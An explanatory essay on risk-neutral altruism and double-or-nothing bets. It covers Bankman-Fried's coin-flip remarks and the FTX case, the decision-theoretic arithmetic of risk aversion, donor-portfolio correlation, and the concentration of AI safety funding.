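# Risk-neutral altruism, double-or-nothing bets and difference-making risk aversion

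## The 51 percent coin flip and what risk neutrality means

Risk-neutral altruism is the view that someone who wants to do the most good should rank options by the average amount of good expected from each, regardless of how widely the possible results vary. On this view, a certain gain and a gamble with the same average are equally worth choosing, however bad the gamble's losing outcome. The view draws on utilitarian ethics and has many adherents in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and arithmetic to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Most of its applications are undramatic, such as funding a speculative research project instead of a safe one, but it becomes controversial when the whole world is at stake.

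The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried on 6 January 2022, and Conversations with Tyler published the transcript as *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). Bankman-Fried then ran FTX, a large cryptocurrency exchange, and had founded the trading firm Alameda Research. He said he was making money to give it away. He accepted Cowen's description of him as a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who judges outcomes by total welfare, summed over all lives, everywhere and at all times. When Cowen asked whether a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare, he replied, "Yes, that I feel very strongly about." Cowen then proposed a game with a 51 percent chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

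Bankman-Fried first asked to assume that the two Earths sit in "noninteracting universes". Otherwise people from the first might eventually have settled the second, and the copy would add less than a full Earth's worth of value. He also asked how anyone could know that the offer was real, then agreed to take "the pure hypothetical". Cowen pointed out that a player who never stops will almost certainly end with nothing, and asked whether this would "St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence". The St. Petersburg paradox is an eighteenth-century puzzle about a coin-tossing game that has an infinite average payoff but that hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bankman-Fried replied that this would not necessarily happen, since one might also end up in "an enormously valuable existence". He never flatly said he would keep playing, but he defended repeated play and named no point at which he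 would stop. He did admit a difficulty with infinite values, where he said expected value calculations stop working nicely.

### The coin flip in court

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy. Judge Lewis Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fallen crypto mogul Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison* (2024). Blockworks' *SBF's ambitions went too far, judge says when handing down 25-year sentence* reported that, at the sentencing on 28 March 2024, Kaplan described him as someone who, if the odds of avoiding catastrophe were "imperceptibly greater", would be "willing to flip a coin" over whether life and civilization continued.

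Kaplan took this from the trial, not the podcast. Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda and Bankman-Fried's former girlfriend, testified on 10 October 2023 (Marginal Revolution, *Blast from the past, SBF edition*, 2023) that he had talked of being happy to flip a coin that might destroy the world. Press accounts differ on how much better the world would have to be if he won. The Inquirer has "twice as good" and Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) has at least twice as good, but Ellison's own words were "more than twice as good", a difference that matters for the arithmetic below. Axios reported that Kaplan called this way of thinking "a leitmotif" of his judgment of the whole case. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, set the judge's remark beside the podcast transcript, and many readers have since treated the two as one story.

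Ellison appears to have taken a similar view of money. A February 2021 Tumblr post that commentators attribute to her said that most people refuse endless double-or-nothing coin flips because their utility grows more like the logarithm of their wealth. The post dismissed such people as "lame and not EAs" (effective altruists) and added, "this blog endorses double-or-nothing coin flips and high leverage." The forum post *Who's at fault for FTX's wrongdoing* attributes a since-deleted Tumblr blog to her outright, but Business Insider reported only that Tumblr accounts were "thought to be linked" to her.

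Critics quickly connected risk neutrality to FTX's conduct. Constantin, in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, traced the leadership's behaviour to a cluster of contrarian beliefs about probability and risk. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism*, complained that several of the movement's own websites had approvingly promoted Bankman-Fried's philosophy. Kaplan also saw a link, saying that Bankman-Fried had weighed the risk of getting caught against the chance of large gains. This is some evidence about how one believer behaved, but poor evidence about whether the belief is true, because the legal case did not depend on that. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, and ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes its reasoning that the fraud was complete once he moved customers'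 money to Alameda, however strongly he believed that he could return it.

### One round of the game

The expected value of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. To apply this to Cowen's game, score the world as it stands at 1, two Earths at 2 and nothing at 0. Playing one round then has an expected value of

0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02,

against 1 for declining. To be risk-neutral about some quantity is to rank options by the expected amount of that quantity alone, so an agent who is risk-neutral about total welfare plays. The margin is small, two hundredths of an Earth, but any margin is enough. With a prize of exactly double, the break-even probability is one half. With a fair coin, the prize has to be more than double, which is why Ellison's version of the remark fits a risk-neutral speaker and the Inquirer's version describes someone who should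 be indifferent. Nothing in the calculation registers that the losing branch is the end of everything, beyond the zero. Over many rounds the average keeps growing while the chance of survival shrinks towards nothing, and a later section works through that.

The scores of 2, 1 and 0 are based on the assumption that a doubled world is twice as valuable as this one. We will accept this for now.

The term "utility function" makes "risk-neutral" ambiguous. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent's choices under risk maximize the expected value of those numbers. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, illustrates expected utility with a trip to the beach. If cold weather gives utility 2, warm weather 3 and hot weather 6, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the trip has an expected utility of 0.4 + 1.2 + 2.4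 = 4. Anyone who chooses by expected utility is risk-neutral about utility by definition. But utility need not increase linearly with money, lives or total welfare, so someone can maximize expected utility and still refuse Cowen's game.

### Five different things called risk aversion

Buchak defines risk aversion in some good as a preference for possible amounts that are less spread out around the same average. For example, a risk-averse person would prefer 50 units for sure to an even chance of 25 or 75. People may turn down a favourable gamble for quite different reasons, and arguments about altruism and risk often fail because they respond to one of these reasons as if it were another.

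The most familiar reason to decline the bet is diminishing returns to money. *Risk neutrality in EA* (2022) gives the example of a person whose first dollar may buy food and whose hundred-thousandth goes towards a summer holiday. The essay finds risk neutrality about wellbeing fairly reasonable and risk neutrality about dollars "completely bonkers". Charities face diminishing returns too. Suppose a vaccination programme can reach 1,000 children with its first $100,000 but only 400 more with the next, because the remaining villages are remote. Keeping $100,000 means 1,000 vaccinated children, while staking it on a 51 percent chance of $200,000 means 0.51 × 1,400, or 714, on average. A director who is risk-neutral about children vaccinated would therefore decline the bet, and she is risk-averse about dollars only because the second $100,000 reaches fewer children.

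Another reason is that extra welfare itself might count for less the more there already is. The utility function would then be concave, meaning that it rises by less with each extra unit, so an agent prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of total welfare, which is now 100 units. Declining Cowen's game gives a utility of 10, while playing gives an expected utility of 0.51 × √200, or about 7.2. This agent would want at least about a 71 percent chance of winning before playing. The second hundred units of welfare are as real as the first but add less utility, whereas in the remote villages example the obstacle was a practical one in turning resources into welfare.

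Buchak's own proposal changes the weights on outcomes but keeps their values the same. Her risk-weighted expected utility starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds each improvement above it, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. In the beach example, a cautious agent might square the probabilities, giving the 0.8 chance of at least warm weather a weight of 0.64 and the 0.4 chance of hot weather a weight of 0.16. The trip is then worth 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12 instead of 4. In Cowen's game, squaring gives the chance of two Earths a weight of about 0.26, so playing is worth about 0.52 and declining is worth 1.

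Like the agent with the square-root scale, this agent needs a 71 percent chance before playing, so one bet on the whole world cannot show which of the two someone is. Small bets can distinguish them. If each is offered a 51 percent chance of raising total welfare from 100 units to 101 and a 49 percent chance of lowering it to 99, the square-root agent accepts, because the curve is nearly straight over such a small range. The agent who squares probabilities values the gamble at 99 + 0.26 × 2, or about 99.5, and refuses. Buchak is right to insist that the two are not the same view in different notation.

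*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes risk aversion about the total value in the world from risk aversion about the difference one makes, meaning how much better things go than if one had done nothing. Imagine a donor choosing between a clinic that will certainly save ten lives and a project with a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people. The project saves 8,000 lives on average, but she picks the clinic because the project will almost surely achieve nothing. Aversion to bad outcomes for the world does not explain her choice, since the project makes the worst outcome less likely. She dislikes the prospect of having made no difference herself. Greaves and colleagues report meeting this pattern often, though only anecdotally, among people choosing between poverty relief and work on existential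 risks, meaning threats such as human extinction.

Lastly, people dislike unknown probabilities. Buchak's beachgoer might have several forecasts, under which the trip is worth 3.3, 4 or 4.7. A maximally ambiguity-averse person values the trip at 3.3, the lowest. Suppose the chance of winning Cowen's game were somewhere between 40 and 62 percent, with 51 in the middle. The expected value of playing would be between 0.80 and 1.24, compared with 1 for declining, so someone who goes by the lowest figure would decline. Ambiguity aversion gives no reason to refuse the game Cowen described, because he stipulated the odds. It would matter if the odds were uncertain, a possibility Bankman-Fried raised in his aside about how one would really know.

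A person might also refuse the gamble for reasons unrelated to risk, for instance because nobody asked the rest of humanity for consent. That objection applies even if the gamble is a good one.

### Which quantity?

The claim that altruists should be risk-neutral therefore needs to specify whether it is about utility or money. Every expected-utility maximizer is risk-neutral about utility, but this doesn't determine which coin flips they should accept. Whether altruists should be risk-neutral about money depends on how quickly a cause runs out of good uses for it. Bankman-Fried once argued on Twitter that there is essentially no reason for risk aversion over thousands or millions of dollars when global problems cost trillions. That may well be correct, but it concerns modest sums, whereas his answer to Cowen concerned total welfare at any scale, including all of it at once.

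The modest claim does not imply the sweeping one, as the square-root agent shows. To bet one unit of welfare out of a hundred, she needs a winning chance of only about 50.1 percent, so in everyday giving nobody could tell her from a risk-neutral altruist. To bet all hundred units, she needs about 71 percent, and she is consistent in both cases. Risk neutrality about welfare also does not imply risk neutrality about dollars, as the vaccination director showed.

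Maximizing the expected difference one makes, at stakes of any size, ranks acts exactly as maximizing expected total welfare does, so it is not a middle position. The expected difference an act makes is the expected total welfare if one does it minus the expected total if one does nothing, and the second figure is the same for every act. Someone who follows either approach will play Cowen's game. A defender of the coin flip therefore needs an argument about very large stakes in particular, which observations about how small a typical donor is do not provide.

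The question matters for advanced AI because some strategies accept a higher chance of catastrophe in exchange for a higher chance of a very good outcome. Racing, for example, means building advanced AI as fast as possible to get there before rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious course gives an 80 percent chance of a future worth 1, that racing gives a 60 percent chance of a future worth 1.5, and that both otherwise end in a catastrophe worth 0. A planner who is risk-neutral about total welfare races, since 0.9 exceeds 0.8, and accepts double the risk of catastrophe. The square-root agent and the agent who squares probabilities both choose caution, even if they agree with the risk-neutral planner about every probability and every fact about the technology.

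## Why small donors are told to be risk-neutral, and where the argument stops

Carl Shulman made the case for risk-neutral giving in *Salary or startup?* (2012), written for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which helps people do good through their work. He was then its director of careers research. His example was a Google engineer thinking of founding a company, and he took his figures from Robert Hall and Susan Woodward, who followed thousands of American startups after they received venture capital. About two thirds of the founding teams ended up with shares worth less than $1 million, but a few made so much that the average was $9.2 million. For founders who want the money for themselves, the gamble is worth much less than that average. Hall and Woodward calculated that if founders' utility rises with the logarithm of their wealth, so that each doubling adds the same amount,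 they should swap the gamble for a sure $2 million. With the stronger risk aversion that economists often assume, they should accept less than $1 million.

An engineer who plans to give the money away has less reason to avoid risk, because his tenth donation can vaccinate a tenth child, while a tenth pair of shoes would do little for him. Shulman concluded that such a donor can often treat a sure donation of $1,000 as no better than a one-in-ten chance of donating $10,000, so long as his donations don't become huge relative to the cause. The engineer might, for example, stop giving $10,000 from his salary and instead promise half of any startup proceeds above $10 million.

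Tomasik (2013) argued similarly that sparing ten animals is ten times as good as sparing one, even if the donor does not feel ten times as pleased. He also concluded that a risk-neutral donor should give everything to the charity with the highest expected value, because splitting the money lowers the expected value of the donation. He limited both points to large charities that can absorb more money.

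The smallness argument assumes that a donor cares how much good gets done, whoever does it, and that the good done in a cause depends on its total funding from all donors. It also assumes that returns to that total diminish gradually. *Risk neutrality in EA* quotes the Effective Altruism Forum as saying that they "diminish much more slowly" than the usefulness of money to one person. Finally, it assumes that her stake is a tiny part of the total and that other donors' money does not rise and fall with hers. Each extra dollar then does almost as much good as the last over the narrow range of totals her bet could produce, so she should choose the bet that brings in the most money on average. The premise about other donors is shaky, as Tomasik noted, because giving falls everywhere when markets do.

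### The cost of curvature

How small the stake has to be is a matter of arithmetic. Let V(T) be the good that a total of T dollars does, and let W be the current total, including the donor's own money. A double-or-nothing bet of s dollars leaves the cause with W + s or W − s. For small s, V(W + s) is close to

V(W) + V′s + ½V″s²,

where V′ is the good done by the next dollar and V″ is the rate at which that figure changes as funding grows, which is negative if returns diminish. Losing gives the same expression with −s in place of s. If the chance of winning is p, the expected change in value is therefore about

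(2p − 1)V′s − ½|V″|s².

For any smooth curve, the gain from favourable odds grows in proportion to the stake, while the loss from curvature grows with the square of the stake. Cutting the stake to a tenth cuts the gain to a tenth but the loss to a hundredth, so any favourable bet is worth taking if it is small enough.

A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of a cause's funding does the same amount of good. Rob Wiblin, then head of research at 80,000 Hours, has said from memory that this follows from the organization's framework for comparing problems if tractability is held fixed. With V(T) = ln T, V′ is 1/W and V″ is −1/W² at funding level W. Suppose a cause has $10 billion and a donor can stake $1 million on a double-or-nothing bet with a 51 percent chance of winning. The expected gain is 0.02 × 10⁻⁴, or 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the loss from curvature is ½ × 10⁻⁸,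 or 5 × 10⁻⁹. These are equivalent to $20,000 and $50, so the bet is as good as a sure gift of about $19,950 to the cause, and she should take it. The table repeats the calculation for larger stakes.

| Stake | Share of the pool | Gain from the odds | Cost of curvature | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.01% | $20,000 | $50 | about +$20,000 |
| $100 million | 1% | $2 million | $0.5 million | +$1.5 million |
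| $200 million | 2% | $4 million | $2 million | +$2 million |
| $400 million | 4% | $8 million | $8 million | 0 |
| $1 billion | 10% | $20 million | $50 million | −$30 million |

The best stake is $200 million, which the Kelly rule, a formula for sizing repeated bets, also recommends. Beyond $400 million, or 4 percent of the pool, the flip does harm on average. For very large stakes, the approximation understates the harm shown by the exact logarithm. A donor who stakes 99 percent of the pool needs an 87 percent chance of winning, and only certainty would justify staking all of it, because the logarithm falls without limit as funding approaches zero.

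That last result is specific to logarithmic returns. With square-root returns, she would stake the whole pool at a 71 percent chance of winning. At 51 percent, though, she should keep the $10 billion if a second $10 billion would do less than about 96 percent as much good as the first.

Valuing money logarithmically cut the founders' $9.2 million to $2 million, but it makes little difference if they give everything to a $10 billion cause. Calculated from the average payoff in each of Hall and Woodward's brackets, the reduction is then only about $150,000. Shulman's advice to the engineer was therefore sound, and it would be for almost any realistic startup.

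The size of the pool matters much more than the exact shape of the curve. Tomasik guessed that $1 billion would be at most 300 to 500 times as valuable to him as $1 million, since he had needed years to find a few charities with budgets of around $1 million that he thought exceptional. Under logarithmic returns, that ratio corresponds to a total pool of $150 million to $400 million for the causes he cared about. The most he would stake on a 51 percent double-or-nothing flip would then be between $6 million and $16 million. For a start-up charity with few funders, he thought risk aversion rational at much smaller sums, because the first money determines whether the project gets started.

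Bankman-Fried went to the other extreme. In a Twitter thread dismissing risk aversion over thousands or millions of dollars, he pointed out that maximizing the expected logarithm of W plus a trillion dollars is nearly the same as maximizing W when W is far below a trillion. He was correct, and adding the trillion raises the limit for a 51 percent flip to $40 billion, about twice his fortune in 2022. But the trillion was a rough total for everything from global warming to nuclear safety. A donor can only use it if she would be nearly as happy to fund any of those causes as her favourite, and Bankman-Fried preferred some causes to others.

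### A sure billion or a one-in-ten chance of fifteen

In an 80,000 Hours podcast episode released in April 2022, Wiblin told Bankman-Fried that the returns to doing good do not decline much on the scale of what any one person can make, "so you kind of want to just be risk neutral." He said that gambling $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for someone spending it on himself, but "not so crazy" for an altruist. Bankman-Fried completely agreed. He had just estimated that the world could absorb at least $100 billion before good uses ran out.

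The example was poor even on its own terms. With even odds, 2p − 1 is zero, so the bet has no expected gain to offset diminishing returns. A donor whose returns never diminish would be indifferent, and everyone else should refuse. Wiblin partly noticed this as he spoke ("Maybe that's an even bet") and later said he should have used a better comparison.

The episode's written description had a better bet, a choice between $1 billion for certain and a 10 percent chance of $15 billion, and called going for the $15 billion "totally rational". The gamble pays $1.5 billion on average, so anyone who is risk-neutral about dollars takes it. With logarithmic returns, the answer depends on E, the cause's existing funding in billions of dollars. The sure billion adds ln((E + 1)/E), and the gamble adds 0.1 × ln((E + 15)/E) on average. If E is 11, the sure billion adds 0.0870 and the gamble 0.0860, so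 the sure billion is slightly better. If E is 12, the figures are 0.0800 and 0.0811, so the gamble is slightly better. The two options are equal when E is about 11.5, where winning would multiply the cause's funding by about 2.3.

Matthew Yglesias, a journalist, criticized the description, and after FTX collapsed Wiblin published a clarification. He agreed that returns to money are certainly not linear at large scales and that they flatten sooner in niche causes. He thought $15 billion would more than double, and perhaps quintuple, the resources going to the problems Bankman-Fried cared about most, and that the last grant would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as the first. He leaned towards taking $1 billion for certain over a 10 percent chance of $15 billion, but said one could make a theoretical case for either. If the amounts were a thousand times smaller, he would gamble.

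Either option can be better within his range of multiples. If winning multiplies funding by five, the cause has $3.75 billion now, and the sure billion is clearly better (0.236 against 0.161). If winning only doubles funding, the cause has $15 billion now, and the gamble is slightly better.

One commenter still thought altruists should probably take the gamble, arguing that preferring the sure billion implies that an extra $15 billion would cut the good done by a marginal dollar to roughly a third or less. That figure is right if the good done by a marginal dollar falls in a straight line. With a fall to a third, the $15 billion does ten times as much good as $1 billion would at the starting rate, so a 10 percent chance of it does as much expected good as the sure billion. A logarithmic decline is steeper at the start, so a fall by a factor of 2.3 is enough to make the two options equal.

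The commenter also cited evidence about the real curve: Open Philanthropy, then effective altruism's largest funder, had not drastically changed its standard for global health grants after its funds changed substantially. The commenter admitted that the case was harder to make for work on the long-term future, but suggested that it too might absorb very large sums, for example through a stake in the chipmaker TSMC. Wiblin replied that a controlling stake would tie up more than $200 billion, around a hundred times what he recalled anyone having spent on targeted AI alignment work. The commenter put the movement's money at about $60 billion when the episode came out and $20 billion after the crash, and at either figure logarithmic returns favour the gamble. The commenter is probably right about the full range of causes effective altruists might fund, but Wiblin is probably right about the narrower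 causes that Bankman-Fried preferred.

Some of Wiblin's reasons for caution lie outside the calculation. Once a foundation exists, people build organisations and careers on the expectation of its money, and a lost bet can leave them without funding. A risky venture can also do harm, so its worst result may be far worse than no effect. As another commenter pointed out, bankruptcy limits what an owner can lose but passes the remaining losses to creditors. The formula above assumes that a losing donor loses only the stake, but FTX's losses exceeded that by billions of dollars.

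Wiblin defended his original emphasis by saying that more than 99.9 percent of his listeners would never deal with billions of dollars. The advice was reasonable for them, but his guest was one of the few people it did not fit.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

A donor might accept all of this about money and still be risk-averse about welfare, like the square-root agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that expected utility theory allows this even for a total utilitarian. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), the philosopher Christian Tarsney regards this as a gap, since the usual axioms do not require anyone to prefer a 50 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51 percent chance of saving ten. He fills most of the gap with stochastic dominance, a principle that hardly any decision theorist disputes.

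Option A stochastically dominates option B if A is at least as likely as B to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads, even though the second ticket does better when the coin lands heads. The principle is that one should never choose a dominated option. On its own, this principle is very permissive. In Tarsney's basic example, a gamble is equally likely to save two lives or lose one. Neither the gamble nor doing nothing dominates the other, because the gamble is more likely to save two lives and doing nothing is more likely to avoid losing any.

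The result is different when the agent cares about the total value of the world and does not know how much there already is. For any total x, success lifts the world to x or above if the rest of the world was up to two units short, and failure lowers it below x if the rest was less than one unit above. Success and failure are equally likely, and a two-unit range usually holds more probability than a one-unit range. If the agent's probability density never changes by more than a factor of two over any three-unit range, the gamble raises the chance of reaching x for every x, and so it dominates.

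Tarsney works out how closely this approaches risk neutrality. He supposes the agent is 95 percent sure that the rest of the world's value lies within 500 lives of some central figure, with tails that shrink exponentially (a Laplace distribution). If a gamble has an even chance of costing one life and a chance p of saving two, its expected value is positive when p exceeds 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing when p exceeds about 0.25226. So someone very risk-averse about welfare may refuse a gamble with positive expected value only when p is between those figures. They have more room to refuse long shots. If the prize is 2,000 lives, the expected value is positive when p exceeds 0.00025, but dominance requires a p of about 0.0030, over ten times as much.

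The same method gives a limit for 51 percent flips. Under a Laplace distribution, a flip to gain or lose s lives dominates refusing if s is less than about 4 percent of the distribution's scale parameter, which measures its spread. In the example that parameter is about 167 lives, so the limit is between six and seven lives. The 4 percent figure recurs because both calculations compare the size of the bet with the distance over which a curve bends, though that distance now depends on spread instead of funding. Tarsney thinks that half of a reasonable person's probability about the universe's total value should cover a range at least a billion lives wide, and probably far wider, because nobody knows how many beings exist or how large the universe is. Even at a billion, a Laplace distribution would put the limit at around 29 million lives.

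This result applies to agents whom the funding argument does not cover. The square-root agent already accepted small favourable bets, but the agent who squares probabilities refused a 51 percent flip even for a single unit. Buchak's theory respects stochastic dominance, however, so this agent must accept the flip once she is uncertain enough about the rest of the world's welfare (under a Laplace distribution, a scale parameter of about 25 units is enough). The result does not apply to someone who is averse to having made no difference herself, because she does not take the rest of the world's welfare into account.

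### When the stake is everything

The funding argument uses only the slope and curvature of V at today's total. Two people can agree on both and still disagree completely about how good the world would be at nothing or at double. With a small stake the disagreement never matters, because the bet never takes them to either point. Every round of Cowen's game leads to one or the other, so nobody can work out whether to play from the fact that a vaccination programme has room for another $1,000.

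Repetition doesn't justify risk neutrality here either. Turning down a 1 percent chance of $1,000 for a near-certain $1 looks foolish over 500 such choices, because the gambler then has a better than 99 percent chance of being ahead. But as *In extremely high stakes scenarios it's ok not to maximise* points out, that reasoning "critically relies on repeating the bets." Tarsney adds that most philosophers reject long-run arguments for expected value even in ordinary cases, partly because no real agent faces an infinite run.

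His own argument requires the value of the rest of the world to be independent of both the agent's choice and the gamble's outcome. That condition fails if everything disappears when the coin lands badly. A player who starts with a good world of value B has a 51 percent chance of ending with 2B and a 49 percent chance of ending with zero, while refusing keeps B for certain. Playing offers the only chance of 2B, but refusing guarantees a positive value, so neither option dominates and the choice depends on the agent's own attitude to risk.

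In a thought experiment by Tarsney, Methuselah is the only sentient being who will ever exist, and he must choose between 100 happy years for certain and a 10 percent chance of 1,500. Tarsney finds either choice permissible, although the gamble averages 150 years. He then adds a magic box that will later give Methuselah a random and possibly huge number of happy or unhappy years, whatever he chooses. The gamble now gives Methuselah a better chance of reaching any given total, so he ought to take it. A bet that stakes everything resembles Methuselah's choice without the box.

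If the coin destroys only the Earth, someone who thinks the universe may be full of life elsewhere still has background uncertainty. The 4 percent limit would let her flip if that uncertainty had a scale parameter at least 25 times as large as the stake. But the stake includes the Earth's whole future, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Tarsney cites, has put at as many as 10⁵² lives. It would also be hard to defend the assumption that her background uncertainty is independent of the stake. Much of our uncertainty is about which minds are conscious and how much their experiences are worth, and an error there would raise or lower the value of Earth and of distant civilizations together. An altruist who met both conditions would be accepting the flip because she thought the Earth's value was negligible compared with the rest of the universe, which is a stranger position than the one Bankman-Fried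 defended.

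## Many individual bets as one portfolio, and what happens when they fail together

Many altruists consider careers and projects that will probably fail. *Risk neutrality in EA* quotes 80,000 Hours' advice that someone trying to do good has more reason to choose "high-risk, high-reward options" than someone trying to get richer. According to the portfolio argument, people trying to do good rarely work alone, and if many pursue the same goal, each can take a long shot because their successes and failures average out across the group. Venture capitalists invest on the same principle, expecting most of their companies to fail.

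Suppose twenty people each take on a project with a 10 percent chance of success. Each will probably fail. If the projects are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so the group has about an 88 percent chance of at least one success.

Now suppose that all twenty projects rest on one premise, such as that a certain type of vaccine can work. The premise is 50 percent likely to be true. If it is true, each project succeeds 20 percent of the time, and if it is false, none can succeed. Each person's chance is still 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent, but the group's chance of at least one success is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8²⁰), or 49 percent. The group's chance cannot exceed 50 percent, however many people join. Nobody could discover this from her own odds, which are the same whether or not the projects share a premise. Spreading the projects over several independent premises,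 each 50 percent likely, recovers most of the loss.

| How the twenty projects are arranged | Average number of successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 2 | 88% |
| Four premises, five projects on each | 2 | 81% |
| Two premises, ten projects on each | 2 | 69% |
| One premise, all twenty projects | 2 | 49% |

The average number of successes is the same in every row, so a group that is risk-neutral about that number has no reason to prefer one row to another. Shared premises matter only if the first success is worth more than later ones. Twenty clinics that would each save the same number of lives can all depend on one premise without losing expected value, but twenty attempts at the same vaccine should not, because a second working vaccine adds much less than the first.

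### Donors whose fortunes rise together

The same problem affects money. Paul Christiano initially believed the smallness argument, but in 2013 he explained why he had rejected it. People tend to give a fixed share of their income, so charities have more money when markets do well. Investors also spread their money to reduce risk, so most end up holding something like the whole market. A donor who loses 10 percent of her savings in a bad year can expect other donors to have lost about 10 percent too. It therefore makes little difference whether a cause has one donor or a million, and what matters is how quickly returns diminish for the cause as a whole.

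The previous section's example shows how much this matters. Staking $1 million on a 51 percent double-or-nothing bet was worth about $19,950 to a $10 billion cause with logarithmic returns, but that calculation held everyone else's money fixed. Suppose instead that she wins exactly when the rest of the pool grows by a fifth and loses exactly when it shrinks by a fifth. An extra dollar is worth 1/1.2 of its usual value when she wins and 1/0.8 when she loses. Per dollar staked, the bet is therefore worth

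0.51/1.2 − 0.49/0.8 = −0.19,

and taking it does about as much harm as removing $180,000 from the cause. She would need a 60 percent chance of winning to break even. Cutting the stake doesn't help, because the gain and the loss now shrink in the same proportion.

Christiano still thought that altruists should hold risky investments, but for a different reason. Ordinary investors seem so cautious that shares have earned about 3 percentage points a year more than safe bonds, which he considered ample compensation even for someone with logarithmic returns. He also made an exception for ventures whose results have little to do with the market, such as start-ups. Founders usually have to keep a large stake in their company, because buyers would worry that a founder who had sold out would stop working hard. Most people dislike carrying that risk, so too few found companies, and an altruist who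 can tolerate it can expect a good return for doing so. These reasons still support Shulman's advice to the Google engineer.

### Trammell's case for caution

The economist Philip Trammell took the argument further in 2023. He assumed that a philanthropist should maximize the expected amount of good, and he argued for caution only with money. He noted that his conclusions are compatible with accepting a 51 percent gamble on the world.

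He asks the reader to imagine a billionaire who wants 60 percent of his fortune in shares and 40 percent in bonds, and who divides it among 1,000 managers. If 999 of them follow his wishes, the last manager should too, and she would be wrong to put everything into shares just because she handles only a thousandth of the money. Small donors to a common cause are in her position. Each should decide how risky the whole pool ought to be, compare that with how risky it is, and invest to bring the pool closer to that level.

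Trammell accepts the start-up exception but points out that start-ups carry market risk as well as their own, and that technology start-ups tend to rise and fall more sharply than listed companies. If altruists follow the advice to found them, the pool becomes riskier, so donors without start-ups should invest more cautiously. In his example, the ideal pool would be 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds, and start-ups have twice the market risk of shares. A pool with 30 percent in start-ups then carries as much market risk as the donors want, so everyone without a start-up should hold only bonds. If the movement depends on just a few start-ups, other donors should also look for investments that do well when those companies do badly.

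He also rejects the argument that a young movement should take more risk because it resembles a young worker. Most of the worker's lifetime wealth will come from wages, so she can afford to gamble with her small savings. But wages are steady, while the supply of future donors rises and falls with fashion and the technology industry. Trammell's example of the danger is 2022, when FTX failed, cryptocurrencies crashed, and Meta and Asana, the two companies behind the fortune of the movement's largest donor, lost most of their value. By the estimates quoted earlier, effective altruists' money fell from about $60 billion to $20 billion.

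The most detailed critic in the comments under the essay thought that Trammell's own considerations favoured taking more risk than a typical investor. The critic argued that share prices are only loosely related to global growth, and even more loosely to the needs of poor countries, where natural disasters cause some of the worst problems. The needs of a typical investor in a rich country follow the market much more closely. Like Shulman, the critic noted that a philanthropist can always move on to another recipient, and added that if effective altruism turned out to be a passing fad, its lack of money later would matter less. The critic also corrected a factual error. Trammell had written that an endowment in safe bonds would not have lost value in 2022, but the US Treasury market as a whole lost about 13 percent that year, though cash would have been safe.

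A staff member at Open Philanthropy supported part of this with figures. The foundation had estimated that a 10 percent rise in annual spending on the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, lowers the value of the next dollar by only 3.8 percent, compared with about 10 percent under logarithmic returns. Foreign aid, government budgets in poor countries and subsistence farming also don't follow share prices from year to year. With the flatter curve, the donor who wins and loses with everyone else would need a 54 percent chance of winning instead of 60 percent. Trammell had already objected in his essay that this estimate ignores how other spending moves with markets. He had cited a rougher estimate in which the curve is at least as steep as the logarithm and perhaps more than three times as steep. If it were three times as steep, she would need about 77 percent. The staff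 member thought it very unlikely that correcting for markets would make the curve steeper than the logarithm. In his reply, Trammell agreed that the link between markets and the incomes of the poor might be weak. He also conceded that variety among causes flattens the curve more than he had thought, though not by enough to settle the question.

For global health, the critics probably have the stronger argument, because the incomes of poor farmers and the budgets of their governments make up most of the relevant pool. For causes that rely on a few technology fortunes, Trammell's advice looks much stronger.

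### Who pays for AI safety

AI safety, the field of preventing advanced AI from causing catastrophes, is one of those causes. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists its main funders, though the figures are often best guesses and count some money twice. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $400 million in 2025, Longview Philanthropy $60 million, Macroscopic $30 million and the OpenAI Foundation nothing, so Coefficient Giving provided 82 percent of the four funders' total. The expected amounts for 2026 are $1 billion, $350 million, $100 million and $250 million, in that order, which would reduce its share to 59 percent. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that the number of funders is a poor test of concentration, and that each funder's size and how much grantees rely on it matter more.

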